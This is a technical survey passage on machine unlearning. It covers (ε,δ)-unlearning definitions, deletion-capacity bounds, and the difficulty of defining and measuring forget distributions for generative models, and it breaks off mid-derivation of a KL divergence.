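# Why Unlearning Guarantees Stated over a Data Distribution Are Hard to Give for Generative Models

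## What an unlearning guarantee says, and how it works for a classifier

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a machine-learning model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. The early motive was legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their data, but a model trained on that data can still leak it after it is deleted from the database. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both user data and the models and algorithms derived from it. The range of things to remove has since grown, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) lists copyrighted text, toxic content, outdated facts and dangerous capabilities.

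An unlearning guarantee is a mathematical statement about the result of unlearning, backed by a proof or a test. This is more than a developer gets by trying something and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Most of the theory was developed for classifiers and other predictors, which take an input and return a label or a number. This section starts with classifiers because generative models, which produce text or images, are harder, mostly because some step that works for a classifier no longer works for them.

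### The retrained model as the reference

Suppose a developer trains a model on a set S of n examples, and someone later asks for some of them to be deleted. The examples whose influence must be removed form the forget set, U, and the remaining training examples, S∖U, form the retain set. Unlearning is usually judged against a retrained model, which the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observed in *Making AI Forget You* that for many standard models, retraining is the only way to remove a person's data completely. Because training a large model can take weeks and cost millions, research on unlearning is mostly a search for cheaper ways to get the same result.

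Exact unlearning returns each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data would. One method can achieve this by splitting the training set into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting an example requires retraining only one model. Approximate unlearning only requires a result close to that of retraining, so it needs a definition of "close".

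A retrained model may still do well on the forget set. If one photograph of a cat is removed from a million training images, a classifier retrained on the rest will most likely still label that photograph "cat", because it can learn to recognize cats from the other photographs. Retraining removes the influence of particular examples, but not what the model can also learn from the remaining data.

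### Three distributions under one word

"Distribution" can mean three different things in a sentence about unlearning, and papers often slide between them:

- The data distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which, by assumption, the training examples come. Nobody has a formula for it.
- The output distribution belongs to a single generative model. It is the distribution of the texts, images or other samples that the model produces. A classifier's nearest counterpart is the set of label probabilities it gives for an input.
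- The distribution over trained models exists because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary, and some procedures add noise on purpose, so the same code on the same data returns a different model each time.

Liu's essay contains examples of two of these. In the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, contestants started from one small face-image network and had to produce 512 unlearned models with different random seeds. The organisers compared these with 512 retrained models, so they were comparing distributions over trained models. Liu also discusses the divergence between the output distributions of an unlearned and a retrained model, which compares what two particular models produce. Both comparisons are sensible, but a bound on one does not automatically give a bound on the other.

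### (ε,δ)-unlearning

The standard definition of approximate unlearning concerns the distribution over trained models. The version that most later theory uses comes from Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, who modelled it on differential privacy, a standard under which the result of a randomised computation barely depends on any single record. Write A for the training algorithm, Ā for the unlearning algorithm, and T(S) for whatever extra information about the training set the developer has kept. The pair (A, Ā) achieves (ε,δ)-unlearning for up to m deletions if, for every training set S of size n, every forget set U of at most m examples and every set W of possible models,

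Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped.

On the left, the developer trains on all the data and then deletes U. On the right, the developer trains on the retain set and runs the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. W can be any property of a model, for instance "gives Alice's photograph the label 'Alice' with more than 99% confidence". If the retraining route yields a model with that property 10% of the time, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the deletion route must yield one between about 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. With ε = 1, the upper limit rises to about 27%. Setting ε = δ = 0 gives exact unlearning.

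The empty request on the right lets the developer wait to add noise until the unlearning algorithm runs. Ginart and colleagues' earlier definition compared the unlearned model with the direct output of training, which forces the developer to add noise during training even if nobody ever requests a deletion. T(S) can be anything from the whole training set to a short summary. In a toy example in the conference version of Sekhari and colleagues' paper, the developer trains on four data points, then discards them and keeps only the model and a summary. The person who wants the point [4.0, 0.5] deleted supplies that point with the request.

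Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, showed further properties of procedures that keep no side information. If such a procedure leaves the model unchanged on an empty request, then k successive requests raise ε to at most kε, so ten requests at ε = 0.1 leave a guarantee of ε = 1. The inequality also holds after any later processing of the model. Generating a text is a kind of processing, so the inequality limits how much likelier "train, delete, generate" is to print a given phone number than "retrain, generate", where the probability averages over the randomness of both training and generation. A guarantee about the texts does not imply one about the weights, because two models can produce identical texts from quite different weights, which W could then separate easily.

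This definition does not involve D. The inequality has to hold for every training set, whether or not the set was sampled from a distribution, so proving it requires no knowledge of where the data came from. But the definition also doesn't require the model to be any good. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same useless model satisfies it with ε = δ = 0.

### Population risk and deletion capacity

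Quality is where the data distribution comes in. Let the loss f(w, z) be a number for how badly a model with parameters w does on an example z. The population risk is the model's expected loss on a fresh example,

F(w) = E_{z∼D}[f(w, z)],

and the excess population risk is F(w) minus the smallest value that F can take. Before 2021, Sekhari and colleagues point out, work on unlearning had looked at the empirical risk instead, meaning the average loss on the training examples. The two can come apart badly even in the simplest problem there is.

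In mean estimation with loss (w − z)², the average of the training examples minimises the empirical risk. Deletion is easy because the new average can be computed from the old one and the deleted examples, and it is exactly what retraining would give. Suppose the examples are 1,000 fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and 500 of them are ones. The best possible w is 1/2, which the average matches. If 100 people ask for deletion and all of them hold ones, the new average is 400/900, or 0.444. This still minimises the empirical risk on the remaining data, but it is 0.056 below the best w for the coin. Excess population risk in this problem is the squared error, so it rises from zero to about 0.003, and it passes 0.01 at the 167th such deletion. The risk rises this much because everyone who asked held a one; 100 random deletions would have barely raised it.

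Deletion capacity puts a number on this. For a pair of training and unlearning algorithms that achieve (ε,δ)-unlearning, it is the largest m for which

E[ max over U ⊆ S with |U| ≤ m of F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − min F ] ≤ 0.01,

where the expectation runs over random training sets of n examples from D and over the randomness of the algorithms. The maximum inside means that the forget set is the worst one possible given the data. Huang and Canonne let the threshold be any α rather than 0.01. Some limit always applies. Sekhari and colleagues construct a loss and a data distribution for which, at ε = 1 and δ ≤ 0.005, no procedure can delete more than a fixed fraction of the training set within the threshold, even with the whole retain set at hand.

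Below that ceiling, the number of parameters d decides a lot. A model trained with differential privacy strong enough to hide any m examples needs no deletion step at all, since its distribution was already nearly the same without them. That route allows of order n/d^(1/2) deletions. Sekhari and colleagues get to order n/d^(1/4) by using the deleted examples themselves together with a stored d × d matrix of second derivatives, and adding a little noise. In full, their capacity is at least

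c · n√ε / (d · log(1/δ))^(1/4).

The proof needs the loss to be convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is global), Lipschitz (its slope never exceeds a fixed bound) and Hessian-Lipschitz (its curvature changes at a bounded rate). The constant c depends on those bounds.

For n = 1,000,000 training examples and d = 10,000 parameters, d^(1/4) is 10 and d^(1/2) is 100. Ignoring constants, the method that uses the forget set can delete 100,000 examples, while differential privacy can delete 10,000.

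The constants ignored in that estimate make a large difference. For procedures without side information and a general convex loss, Huang and Canonne found the exact rate to be nεα/√(d·log(1/δ)). With α = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the 10,000 falls to about 27, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. These rates are useful for ranking methods and for seeing what happens as d grows, but a developer can't use them to work out how many requests a particular model can take.

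### Forget data that resemble the rest, and forget data that do not

*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) settled the open question of whether the factor of d is necessary, at least for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive value. The paper treats two cases. In the in-distribution case, all n examples come from D, the distribution the model will be tested on, and an adversary picks which ones to delete. In the out-of-distribution case, only the retain set comes from D, and the forget set can be anything.

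For in-distribution deletion, the capacity is of order n√α, regardless of the dimension. The procedure continues the optimisation on the retain set, starting from the trained model, and adds noise at the end. Allouah and colleagues also restate the earlier capacities for this class of losses with α included, which makes the comparison fairer than using powers of d alone. The values in the last column are calculated, still without constants and logarithms.

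| Procedure | Order of deletion capacity | n = 1,000,000, d = 10,000, α = 0.01, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training, no deletion step | n√(αε/d) | 1,000 |
| Correction with stored second derivatives, plus noise | n · min(α, √α · ε^(1/4)/d^(1/4)) | 10,000 |
| Continued optimisation on the retain set, plus noise | n√α | 100,000 |

The coin-flip example shows why the limit on deletions is n√α. Deleting m well-chosen examples shifts an average by on the order of m/n, and the excess risk is the square of that shift. The excess risk therefore reaches α when m is on the order of n√α.

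Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, have since found the best excess risk that any (ε,δ)-unlearning procedure can reach on such losses, up to a factor that depends on how stretched the bowl is:

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The term 1/n is the ordinary cost of learning from a finite sample. The other term is the cost of deletion, and full retraining pays it too, at (m/n)². Approximate unlearning could in principle do better than retraining by quietly holding on to some of what the deleted data taught, and the exponential factor measures how much better. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1 that factor is 0.9998. Halving the cost would take an ε of about 3,466, and a guarantee that allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^3466 guarantees nothing. So at any ε worth having, a model of this size gains essentially no accuracy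 over retraining, and what approximate unlearning can save is computing time. (Regehr and colleagues also found a mistake in the accuracy analysis of Allouah and colleagues, whose corrected version changes numerical constants in the proposition and leaves the rates alone.)

Out-of-distribution deletion makes accuracy easier to preserve but can make unlearning slower. The retain set is still an untouched sample from D, so n − |U| of order 1/α is enough for accuracy. But the unlearning phase starts from the model trained on all the data. Allouah and colleagues prove that for some strongly convex loss, whatever the retain set, a single out-of-distribution example can put that starting point arbitrarily far from the retrained model. For example, adding one point a billion units away to a million ordinary points shifts their mean by about a thousand units, and the set-up places no limit on how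 far away the added point can be. Unlearning can then take longer than retraining from scratch.

Their remedy works during training, before the forget set is known. At every gradient step, the algorithm discards the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, so a few extreme examples cannot pull the model far. The unlearning time then no longer depends on the forget data. This holds for forget sets of up to a third of the training data, or less if the bowl is badly stretched. On a synthetic linear regression with 1,000 examples, unlearning could take ten times as long without this protection.

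*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes most unlearning theory as confined to low dimensions and convex objectives, with the fundamental limits largely unknown. Regehr and colleagues established the limit for one convex class soon afterwards. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies long runs of deletion requests, also uses population risk. It bounds that risk along a whole path of T deletions, and the degradation shrinks as n grows, at order √T/n^(3/2) up to logarithms when the certificate covers the full path. The indistinguishability result of Allouah and colleagues covers some non-convex problems, such as principal component analysis, but it requires the loss to have a single global minimum. A neural network's loss normally has many, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes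 the weights but not the function.

### Checking a classifier with a held-out sample

The theorems are therefore of little use to a developer with a neural classifier. But the developer can give a guarantee about accuracy without a theorem about training.

Let the loss be 1 when the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right, so that population risk is simply the error rate on D. Collect N fresh labelled examples from D and count the fraction that the unlearned classifier gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives

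Pr(|observed error rate − true error rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

For a margin of t = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so N ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or at least 18,445 examples.

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the training set, the number of parameters or the shape of the loss surface, so it works equally well for a linear model and a network with a billion weights. D is unknown, as it is elsewhere in machine learning, but the check doesn't require a formula for it. Besides the independent sample, it requires only that anyone can compute the loss on each labelled example and that the loss is bounded. The bound prevents examples too rare to appear in the sample from changing the average loss over D by much.

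Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many examples, about 1.84 million. Estimating the error rates of an unlearned and a retrained classifier on the same sample, both to within 0.01 simultaneously, takes 21,911 examples and gives their difference to within 0.02. Picking the best of 100 candidate models on the sample takes 41,471, since each candidate is another chance for a lucky result. A loss that ranges from 0 to B needs B² times as many examples for the same margin. The examples have to be fresh, because the inequality no longer applies if the developer keeps adjusting the deletion procedure until the score on those 18,445 looks good.

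The check measures population risk and doesn't test ε or δ. The original classifier, trained on all the data with nothing deleted, would normally pass it. For the indistinguishability half of the guarantee, a developer has to rely on a proof about the algorithm, or run training and unlearning many times and compare the two collections of models, as the challenge did with its 512 pairs.

The check also covers D as a whole, not individual kinds of image within it. If the forget set represents a kind of image that makes up 0.01% of D, a sample of 18,445 will contain about two such images. Estimating the error rate on that kind alone requires a fresh sample of it, so someone has to be able to identify such images and find more of them.

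### Distances between distributions

A generative model has no error rate in this sense. The natural counterpart is a distance between its output distribution and a target, such as the output distribution of a retrained model or a data distribution with the unwanted part removed. Two measures of this distance are most common in the literature.

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken under P:

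KL(P‖Q) = E_{x∼P}[ log( P(x)/Q(x) ) ].

For continuous data such as images, probability densities replace the probabilities. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

It lies between 0 and 1.

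The same leak can be negligible or infinite, depending on the measure used and the order of its arguments. Suppose a retrained language model never prints a certain phone number, while the unlearned model prints it in one output out of a thousand and otherwise has the same output distribution. The total variation distance between them is 0.001. The KL divergence of the retrained model from the unlearned one is also about 0.001, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the unlearned model sometimes produces an output to which the retrained model gives probability zero.

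Both measures can also compare distributions over trained models, which connects them to the earlier definition. Unlearning with ε = 0 means that the total variation distance between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models is at most δ. With δ = 0, the absolute value of the log-ratio is at most ε everywhere, so the KL divergence in either direction is also at most ε. Allouah and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. A small KL divergence reported in a paper may refer to any of these comparisons, so it is worth checking which.

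Computing either measure directly requires probabilities. A distribution is implicit when it is available only through samples, with no formula for the probability of a given item. A data distribution is implicit when all anyone has of it is a finite corpus, and a model is implicit when it yields samples but no probabilities, as some image generators do. The classifier's data distribution was also known only through a corpus, but this caused no problem because anyone could compute the loss on each labelled example. KL divergence averages log(P(x)/Q(x)), and computing this for even one item x requires both probabilities. If P is known only through a corpus, P(x) is unknown for every x, including the items in the corpus. If Q belongs to an implicit model, Q(x) is unknown too. Total variation distance is the largest gap in probability over all possible events, and counting samples gives an estimate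 of the gap only for the events that are counted.

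## Why a forget set does not fix the distribution to be forgotten

Someone who asks for deletion normally provides a list of specific items, such as certain photographs, an account, or ten articles. That list is enough for (ε,δ)-unlearning, which compares two training sets that differ by known examples. A guarantee about what a generative model produces must also cover texts that aren't on any list, because the model can rephrase what it has learned. To give such a guarantee, the developer must decide which population the list represents.

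### One forget set, many forget distributions

Write p(x) for the probability of an item x under the data distribution, and split it into two parts:

p(x) = (1 − γ)·p_r(x) + γ·p_f(x).

Here p_r is the retain distribution, p_f is the forget distribution, and γ is the share of the data that belongs to p_f. A developer who knew p, p_f and γ could solve for the rest,

p_r(x) = (p(x) − γ·p_f(x)) / (1 − γ),

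and "behave as if the data had come from p_r" would be a precise target.

The trouble is that p splits in endlessly many ways. Give every item x a number w(x) between 0 and 1, meaning the fraction of its probability that should go. Let γ be the average of w(x) under p, and set p_f(x) = w(x)p(x)/γ and p_r(x) = (1 − w(x))p(x)/(1 − γ). The two parts add up to p for any choice of w, as long as γ is neither 0 nor 1. So even perfect knowledge of the data distribution leaves w open, and a forget set of ten documents gives information about w at ten points. Elsewhere, at least three readings are reasonable:

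- p_f covers only the exact texts in the forget set.
- p_f also covers their paraphrases.
- p_f covers every text that states the same facts.

Statistical inference can't pick the right reading. Suppose 50 documents in a corpus state a fact, and the forget set holds ten of them. Each of the ten has probability 1/10 if p_f is uniform over the ten, and 1/50 if p_f is uniform over all 50. Treated as independent draws, the ten documents are then 5^10, or nearly ten million, times more likely under the narrow reading. But likelihood would favour the narrow reading for any forget set, whatever the person wanted, because it is always highest for a distribution concentrated on the sample itself. The ten documents are also not random draws from anything, since a person chooses them, as when a newspaper lists the articles it owns.

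Requests stated in words are also ambiguous. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could mean the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", it is unclear whether the model should also forget "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France".

### Fifty documents, ten deletions

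Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 50 that give 1931 as the opening year of a certain bridge. Ten are copies of one newspaper article, 15 paraphrase that article, and 25 have other origins, such as engineering reports and encyclopaedias. The newspaper asks the developer to delete its ten copies. Treating the corpus as if it were the whole data distribution, the three readings come out as follows:

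| Reading of p_f | Documents in p_f | γ | Remaining documents that give the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact article | 10 | 0.00001 | 40 |
| The article and its paraphrases | 25 | 0.000025 | 25 |
| Every text that gives the year | 50 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The developer deletes the ten copies and retrains from scratch. This is exact unlearning, with ε = δ = 0. The training data still contains 40 documents that give the year the bridge opened, 80% of the original number. If 40 documents are enough to learn the year from, the retrained model can still produce it.

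This outcome meets the retraining standard. A procedure that used less compute than retraining but made the model forget the year would violate it. Suppose 95% of retraining runs produce a model that knows the year. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the share of the unlearning procedure's models that do not know the year can be at most e^0.1 × 5%, or about 5.5%, so at least about 94.5% must know it.

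A guarantee about the output distribution may not distinguish between readings of the forget set. A model whose unprompted outputs matched p_r under the exact-article reading would give the year in about 40 samples per million. Under the broadest reading, it would never give the year. The total variation distance between these two targets is only 0.00004, so an output distribution proven to be within 0.001 of one is also within 0.00104 of the other. Such a guarantee can't separate a model that can give the year from one that can't, though anyone could do so by asking when the bridge opened. To be useful here, the guarantee must specify which prompts it covers, and choosing those prompts again requires a choice of p_f.

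### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are both called "unlearning". Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of a model. Suppression makes particular content less likely to reach users, through further training, edits to the weights, or a filter that leaves the model unchanged. A model behind a filter may still hold the data. Retraining without the data achieves removal, but the model may still produce the content. In the bridge example, removal is complete but there is little suppression.

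The distinction depends on the kind of information someone wants gone. Observed information is what the developer presents to the model in training, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information appears in no training example, but someone can derive or elicit it from the trained model. Bogen and colleagues add "higher-order concepts", such as Spiderman or how to synthesise a toxic molecule, and admit that the line between these and other latent information is somewhat arbitrary. Removal applies only to observed information, because a dataset contains nothing else to delete.

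They illustrate latent information with two sentences. One says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and the other says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Together, the sentences suggest that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This is also a problem for the mixture, because w(x) scores one document at a time and neither document states that fact. Deleting either one breaks the deduction, but it also removes information about Carlos's plans or where Susan lives. The request to forget where Carlos will be doesn't specify which to delete.

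The boundary of what to forget is hard to draw even for observed information. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman they can find will still have photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other uses. A person who asks an image company to delete pictures of them may mean only solo portraits, or may also want to include family photographs, or even street scenes with them in the background. Each of these boundaries produces a different retrained model, so retraining does not provide the fixed reference it is supposed to. The same unlearned model could match one retrained model but not another.

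Removing a person's data also does not stop a model from making inferences about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one individual's records but with those of many similar people. A user enters the individual's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the individual's health. The inference comes from the prompt and other people's data, so the individual has no data left in the training set to ask the developer to delete.

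A filter that suppresses pictures of Spiderman must recognise him, and its developer probably has to train it on pictures of him. The wider system then keeps the information that the model was meant to lose. A filter strict enough to catch every likeness would probably also block other superheroes in similar colours and parodies that copyright law permits.

### Evidence that models produce what they were not trained on

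The best-documented case is CommonCanvas, a family of image generators that Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained on images whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences (roughly 70 million images in the 2024 conference version). CommonCanvas can therefore stand in for a model retrained from scratch on a web-scale dataset after every unlicensed picture had been deleted.

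Bogen and colleagues prompted it with "Mickey Mouse" and got a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although the only pictures of the character in its training data came from personal photographs, such as those from visits to Disney World. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, did the same with "SpongeBob SquarePants" and got images with the cartoon character's yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. They also obtained images of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

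Alkhatib and colleagues think these pictures probably derive from licensed training photographs that contain some of the character's features, so the pictures are not evidence that the model invented the character from nothing. Most of the Creative Commons images also had no captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues used BLIP-2, a separate pretrained model, to write them. If BLIP-2 had already learned to recognise SpongeBob from unlicensed pictures, it could have put his name in the captions. Alkhatib and colleagues claim training from scratch only for the U-Net, the network that forms the image. The claim that the model was never trained on SpongeBob therefore holds for official artwork but is doubtful for everything else.

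They also report a handful of images, generated with chosen random seeds and settings, and no success rate. The images prove that the model can draw the character, but they don't show how often it would do so for an ordinary user. And although they call the images copyright-infringing, infringement depends on "substantial similarity", which courts judge case by case.

In this example, deleting by licence sets w(x) = 1 for unlicensed pictures and w(x) = 0 for tourists' photographs. A rights-holder who wants the character gone needs a w that is also high on the photographs, so the licence field can't define the p_f they want forgotten.

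For text, Alkhatib and colleagues use a Llama 2 language model whose makers claimed to have erased its knowledge of Harry Potter. When asked about a magical sport played on broomsticks, the model answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball in the books' sport of Quidditch, and credited the sport to Terry Pratchett. This is weaker evidence because the model had learned the books' content before the attempted erasure, so its answer may simply mean that the erasure was incomplete. A fairer comparison would be a language model trained from the start without the books but with Wikipedia's articles about them.

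### When a question belongs to both sides

A developer usually wants a model to fail on questions about the forget data and still answer questions about everything else. But the same question can come from either kind of data, and the model receives the same words whichever document prompted it. Under the exact-article reading, 10 of the 50 documents that could prompt someone to ask when the bridge opened belong to p_f and 40 belong to p_r, so the question is 20% forget and 80% retain (w(x) = 0.2).

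This limits what any method can achieve. Take questions together with their correct answers, and let "success" mean that the model answers correctly. Success is an event, so by the definition of total variation distance,

success rate on retain questions − success rate on forget questions ≤ TV(p_r, p_f),

with both distributions now taken over questions and answers. Imagine an examiner who writes one test from the ten deleted articles and another from the 40 remaining documents. Half of each test asks about facts that both groups share, in the same proportions, and the other half asks about details found in only one group. The distance is 0.5. A model that scores 95% on the retain test must score at least 45% on the forget test, and no unlearning method can avoid this.

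The result changes if the examiner writes the retain test from all 999,990 remaining documents. Questions about the bridge then make up about 0.004% of the test, so if a model refused all of them, its retain score would barely drop. The method would appear to forget perfectly and without side effects, but anyone who relied on the 40 lawful sources would get no answer. Whether a method appears to forget well and keep its general ability therefore depends heavily on how close the retain questions are to the forget questions.

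Prompts that mix forgotten and retained facts are also a problem. A user might ask in one sentence when a bridge opened, which the model should have forgotten, and which river it crosses, which the model should still know. If the model refuses the whole prompt, it fails to name the river, but if it answers, it may reveal the year. Yoon and colleagues list mixed queries, paraphrases and questions in other languages among the simple changes that are often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content.

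Damage can also spread well beyond the shared questions. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 discussion between academic experts and data protection regulators, organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The experts described information in a model as "tangled up". Unlearning dangerous facts about bioweapons may weaken a model in science generally, or even in seemingly unrelated tasks such as writing essays.

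### When nobody can list the documents

The bridge example assumed that someone could count the 50 documents, which is often unrealistic for a large web corpus. The experts at the roundtable noted that one home address can be written in many ways, and that training data are rarely sorted by the person they concern. Deletion laws often work with more clearly defined units, such as everything attached to a user account. According to Gray and Smith, a developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but doing this for every copyrighted text may be infeasible.

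Classifiers also miss some relevant documents and flag some irrelevant ones. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the relevant documents would miss five of the 50. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else in a corpus of a billion documents, the developer would delete about a million irrelevant ones. Changing the classifier's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the boundary of p_f depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses.

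Alkhatib and colleagues note that owners of deployed models often no longer have full access to the original training data. Without it, they can't retrain on the retain set, and they can't use the formula for p_r because p is missing too. Yoon and colleagues suggest substituting the last saved version of the model before the forget data entered training, a smaller retraining study, or a rerun of only the fine-tuning stage. They ask developers to state what the substitute approximates and what it leaves out. For example, the earlier saved version also lacks what the model later learned from data that nobody wanted to remove.

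An outsider faces a harder problem when the corpus is undisclosed. The newspaper knows about its own ten copies but can't see the other 40 documents. It can't tell from the model's response whether the ten copies are gone. If the model still gives the year after the supposed deletion, the developer may have done nothing or may have retrained perfectly without them. If the model refuses to answer, the developer may only have put a filter in front of it.

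Courts could face the same difficulty. Bogen and colleagues consider an AI company that is accused of copying an artist, retrains its model without the artist's work, and gets much the same picture. The company might argue that the work can't have caused the output, but few people could rule out that other copies or imitations of it remain in the training data. A different picture wouldn't prove the artist's case either, because two training runs on identical data can give noticeably different outputs.

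### Which target deserves the name

One response to the difficulty of specifying the forget distribution is to leave it out of the definition of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would give everything else, including refusals and the removal of a person or topic, another name, such as suppression or editing. They argue that a list of training examples is objective, while "forget harmful chemistry" depends on someone's policy about where harmful chemistry starts.

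The strongest case concerns skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. A model that refuses the original problems would pass many tests of forgetting, yet it might keep the general mathematical ability it gained from them. Under the retraining standard, unlearning must remove whatever part of that ability the retrained model lacks. An output rule limited to the original problems would not ensure this.

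They accept that retraining a very large model is often infeasible, but don't think this changes what "unlearning" should mean. They think a developer who can't compare against a retrained model should name a substitute or make a different claim. They answer the complaint that a retrained model may still answer the forbidden question by saying that it should, if the answer is in data the developer was allowed to use. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each came with its own guarantee and a suitable test.

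Alkhatib and colleagues take the opposite view, that unlearning should mean statistical control of what the deployed system produces. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal those facts. They consider the SpongeBob images decisive because the training set is already clean by the retraining standard, which leaves nothing to unlearn, yet the character's owner still has a complaint. Yoon and colleagues could agree about the complaint but call the remedy suppression, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

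The limit in (ε,δ)-unlearning already covers a model's behaviour as well as its weights, so evidence that models with similar weights can behave very differently is a weaker argument for output control than it looks. Alkhatib and colleagues found such evidence by flipping the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This moved each model's weights by at most 2% in overall distance, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. The SpongeBob objection is much stronger because it applies even when unlearning matches retraining perfectly.

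Different legal motives for unlearning can require different things. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, the model's later outputs may not matter, and Alkhatib and colleagues concede that output guarantees alone may not satisfy data-protection law. For fake intimate images of real people, deleting genuine ones from the training set isn't enough, because a model can produce the fakes from what it has learned from other data. Gray and Smith report that the experts in 2025 agreed that most developers relied on suppression filters and that neither retraining nor weight editing was in routine use for unlearning. The experts disagreed about whether a filter counts as unlearning.

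Output control addresses what many people want from unlearning, but it makes the ambiguity of p_f a much more serious problem. A developer can apply the retraining standard directly to the newspaper's ten articles. A promise that the model will give the bridge's opening year at most 1% of the time needs a population of questions to average over, and Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the owner has only a finite sample from p_f. If the developer draws the test questions from the ten articles, a model can pass by refusing questions that resemble them, but it may still give the year to someone who asks how old the bridge was in 1981.

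## Why the error of a generative model is hard to measure from samples

Suppose the newspaper and the developer agree on what p_f covers, which also settles p_r. The developer now wants to know how far the unlearned model's output distribution, q, is from p_r. For the classifier, 18,445 fresh labelled examples were enough to find the error rate to within 0.01. For the generative model, the developer has the model and some held-out text from p_r. What the developer can learn from them depends first on whether the model gives probabilities.

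### Which models give the probability of an item

| Model type | How it produces an item | What a developer can compute for a given item x |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (most language models) | Draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, given the tokens so far | log q(x), exactly |
| Variational autoencoder | Draws a hidden code, then decodes it into an item | A lower bound on log q(x) |
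| Diffusion model (many image generators) | Starts from noise and removes it in many small steps | A lower bound, or a costly numerical estimate |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Passes random noise through a network once | Nothing |

An autoregressive model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so scoring a 100-token text takes 100 of them. On a real server, these probabilities vary slightly even for the same input. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, repeatedly sent the same opening words to five Qwen language models and often got different probabilities. The results depended on the low-level routines in use and on which other requests the server was processing.

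For a variational autoencoder, q(x) is an average over every hidden code that could have produced x. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that models with hidden variables often require difficult integrals like this. Developers instead compute a lower bound, without knowing how far it is below the true value. If the bound for a forgotten photograph falls from −3,000 to −3,500 during unlearning, the photograph may have become less likely, or the bound may only have become looser.

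Diffusion models have a similar lower bound on the likelihood. A developer can also compute the likelihood by converting the noise-removal process into a deterministic flow and integrating along it, but this takes many runs of the network per image and usually relies on a random estimate of one term.

A GAN produces samples but no probabilities, so researchers have tried to estimate its density from the samples. The usual method, a Parzen window estimate, centers a small Gaussian on each sample and treats the sum as the model's density. In the scores that Theis and colleagues list for handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution got 243 nats (units of natural log-probability), while a crude model built by clustering the training images got a higher score of 313. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2013) proposed a better estimator in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*. It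 gives a lower bound on the true log-likelihood and approaches it as the number of generated samples goes to infinity.

In *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models*, Kong and Alfeld (2022) consider a user who can only draw samples and wants to know whether they come from the original model or the retrained one. The most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the samples. They note that it is unclear how to run this test for a GAN, even after the model has been retrained.

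### Held-out text can rank models but gives no distance

A language model is therefore the easiest case, and even there the developer can compute only half of the KL divergence. It splits into two terms:

KL(p_r‖q) = −E_{x∼p_r}[ln q(x)] − H(p_r).

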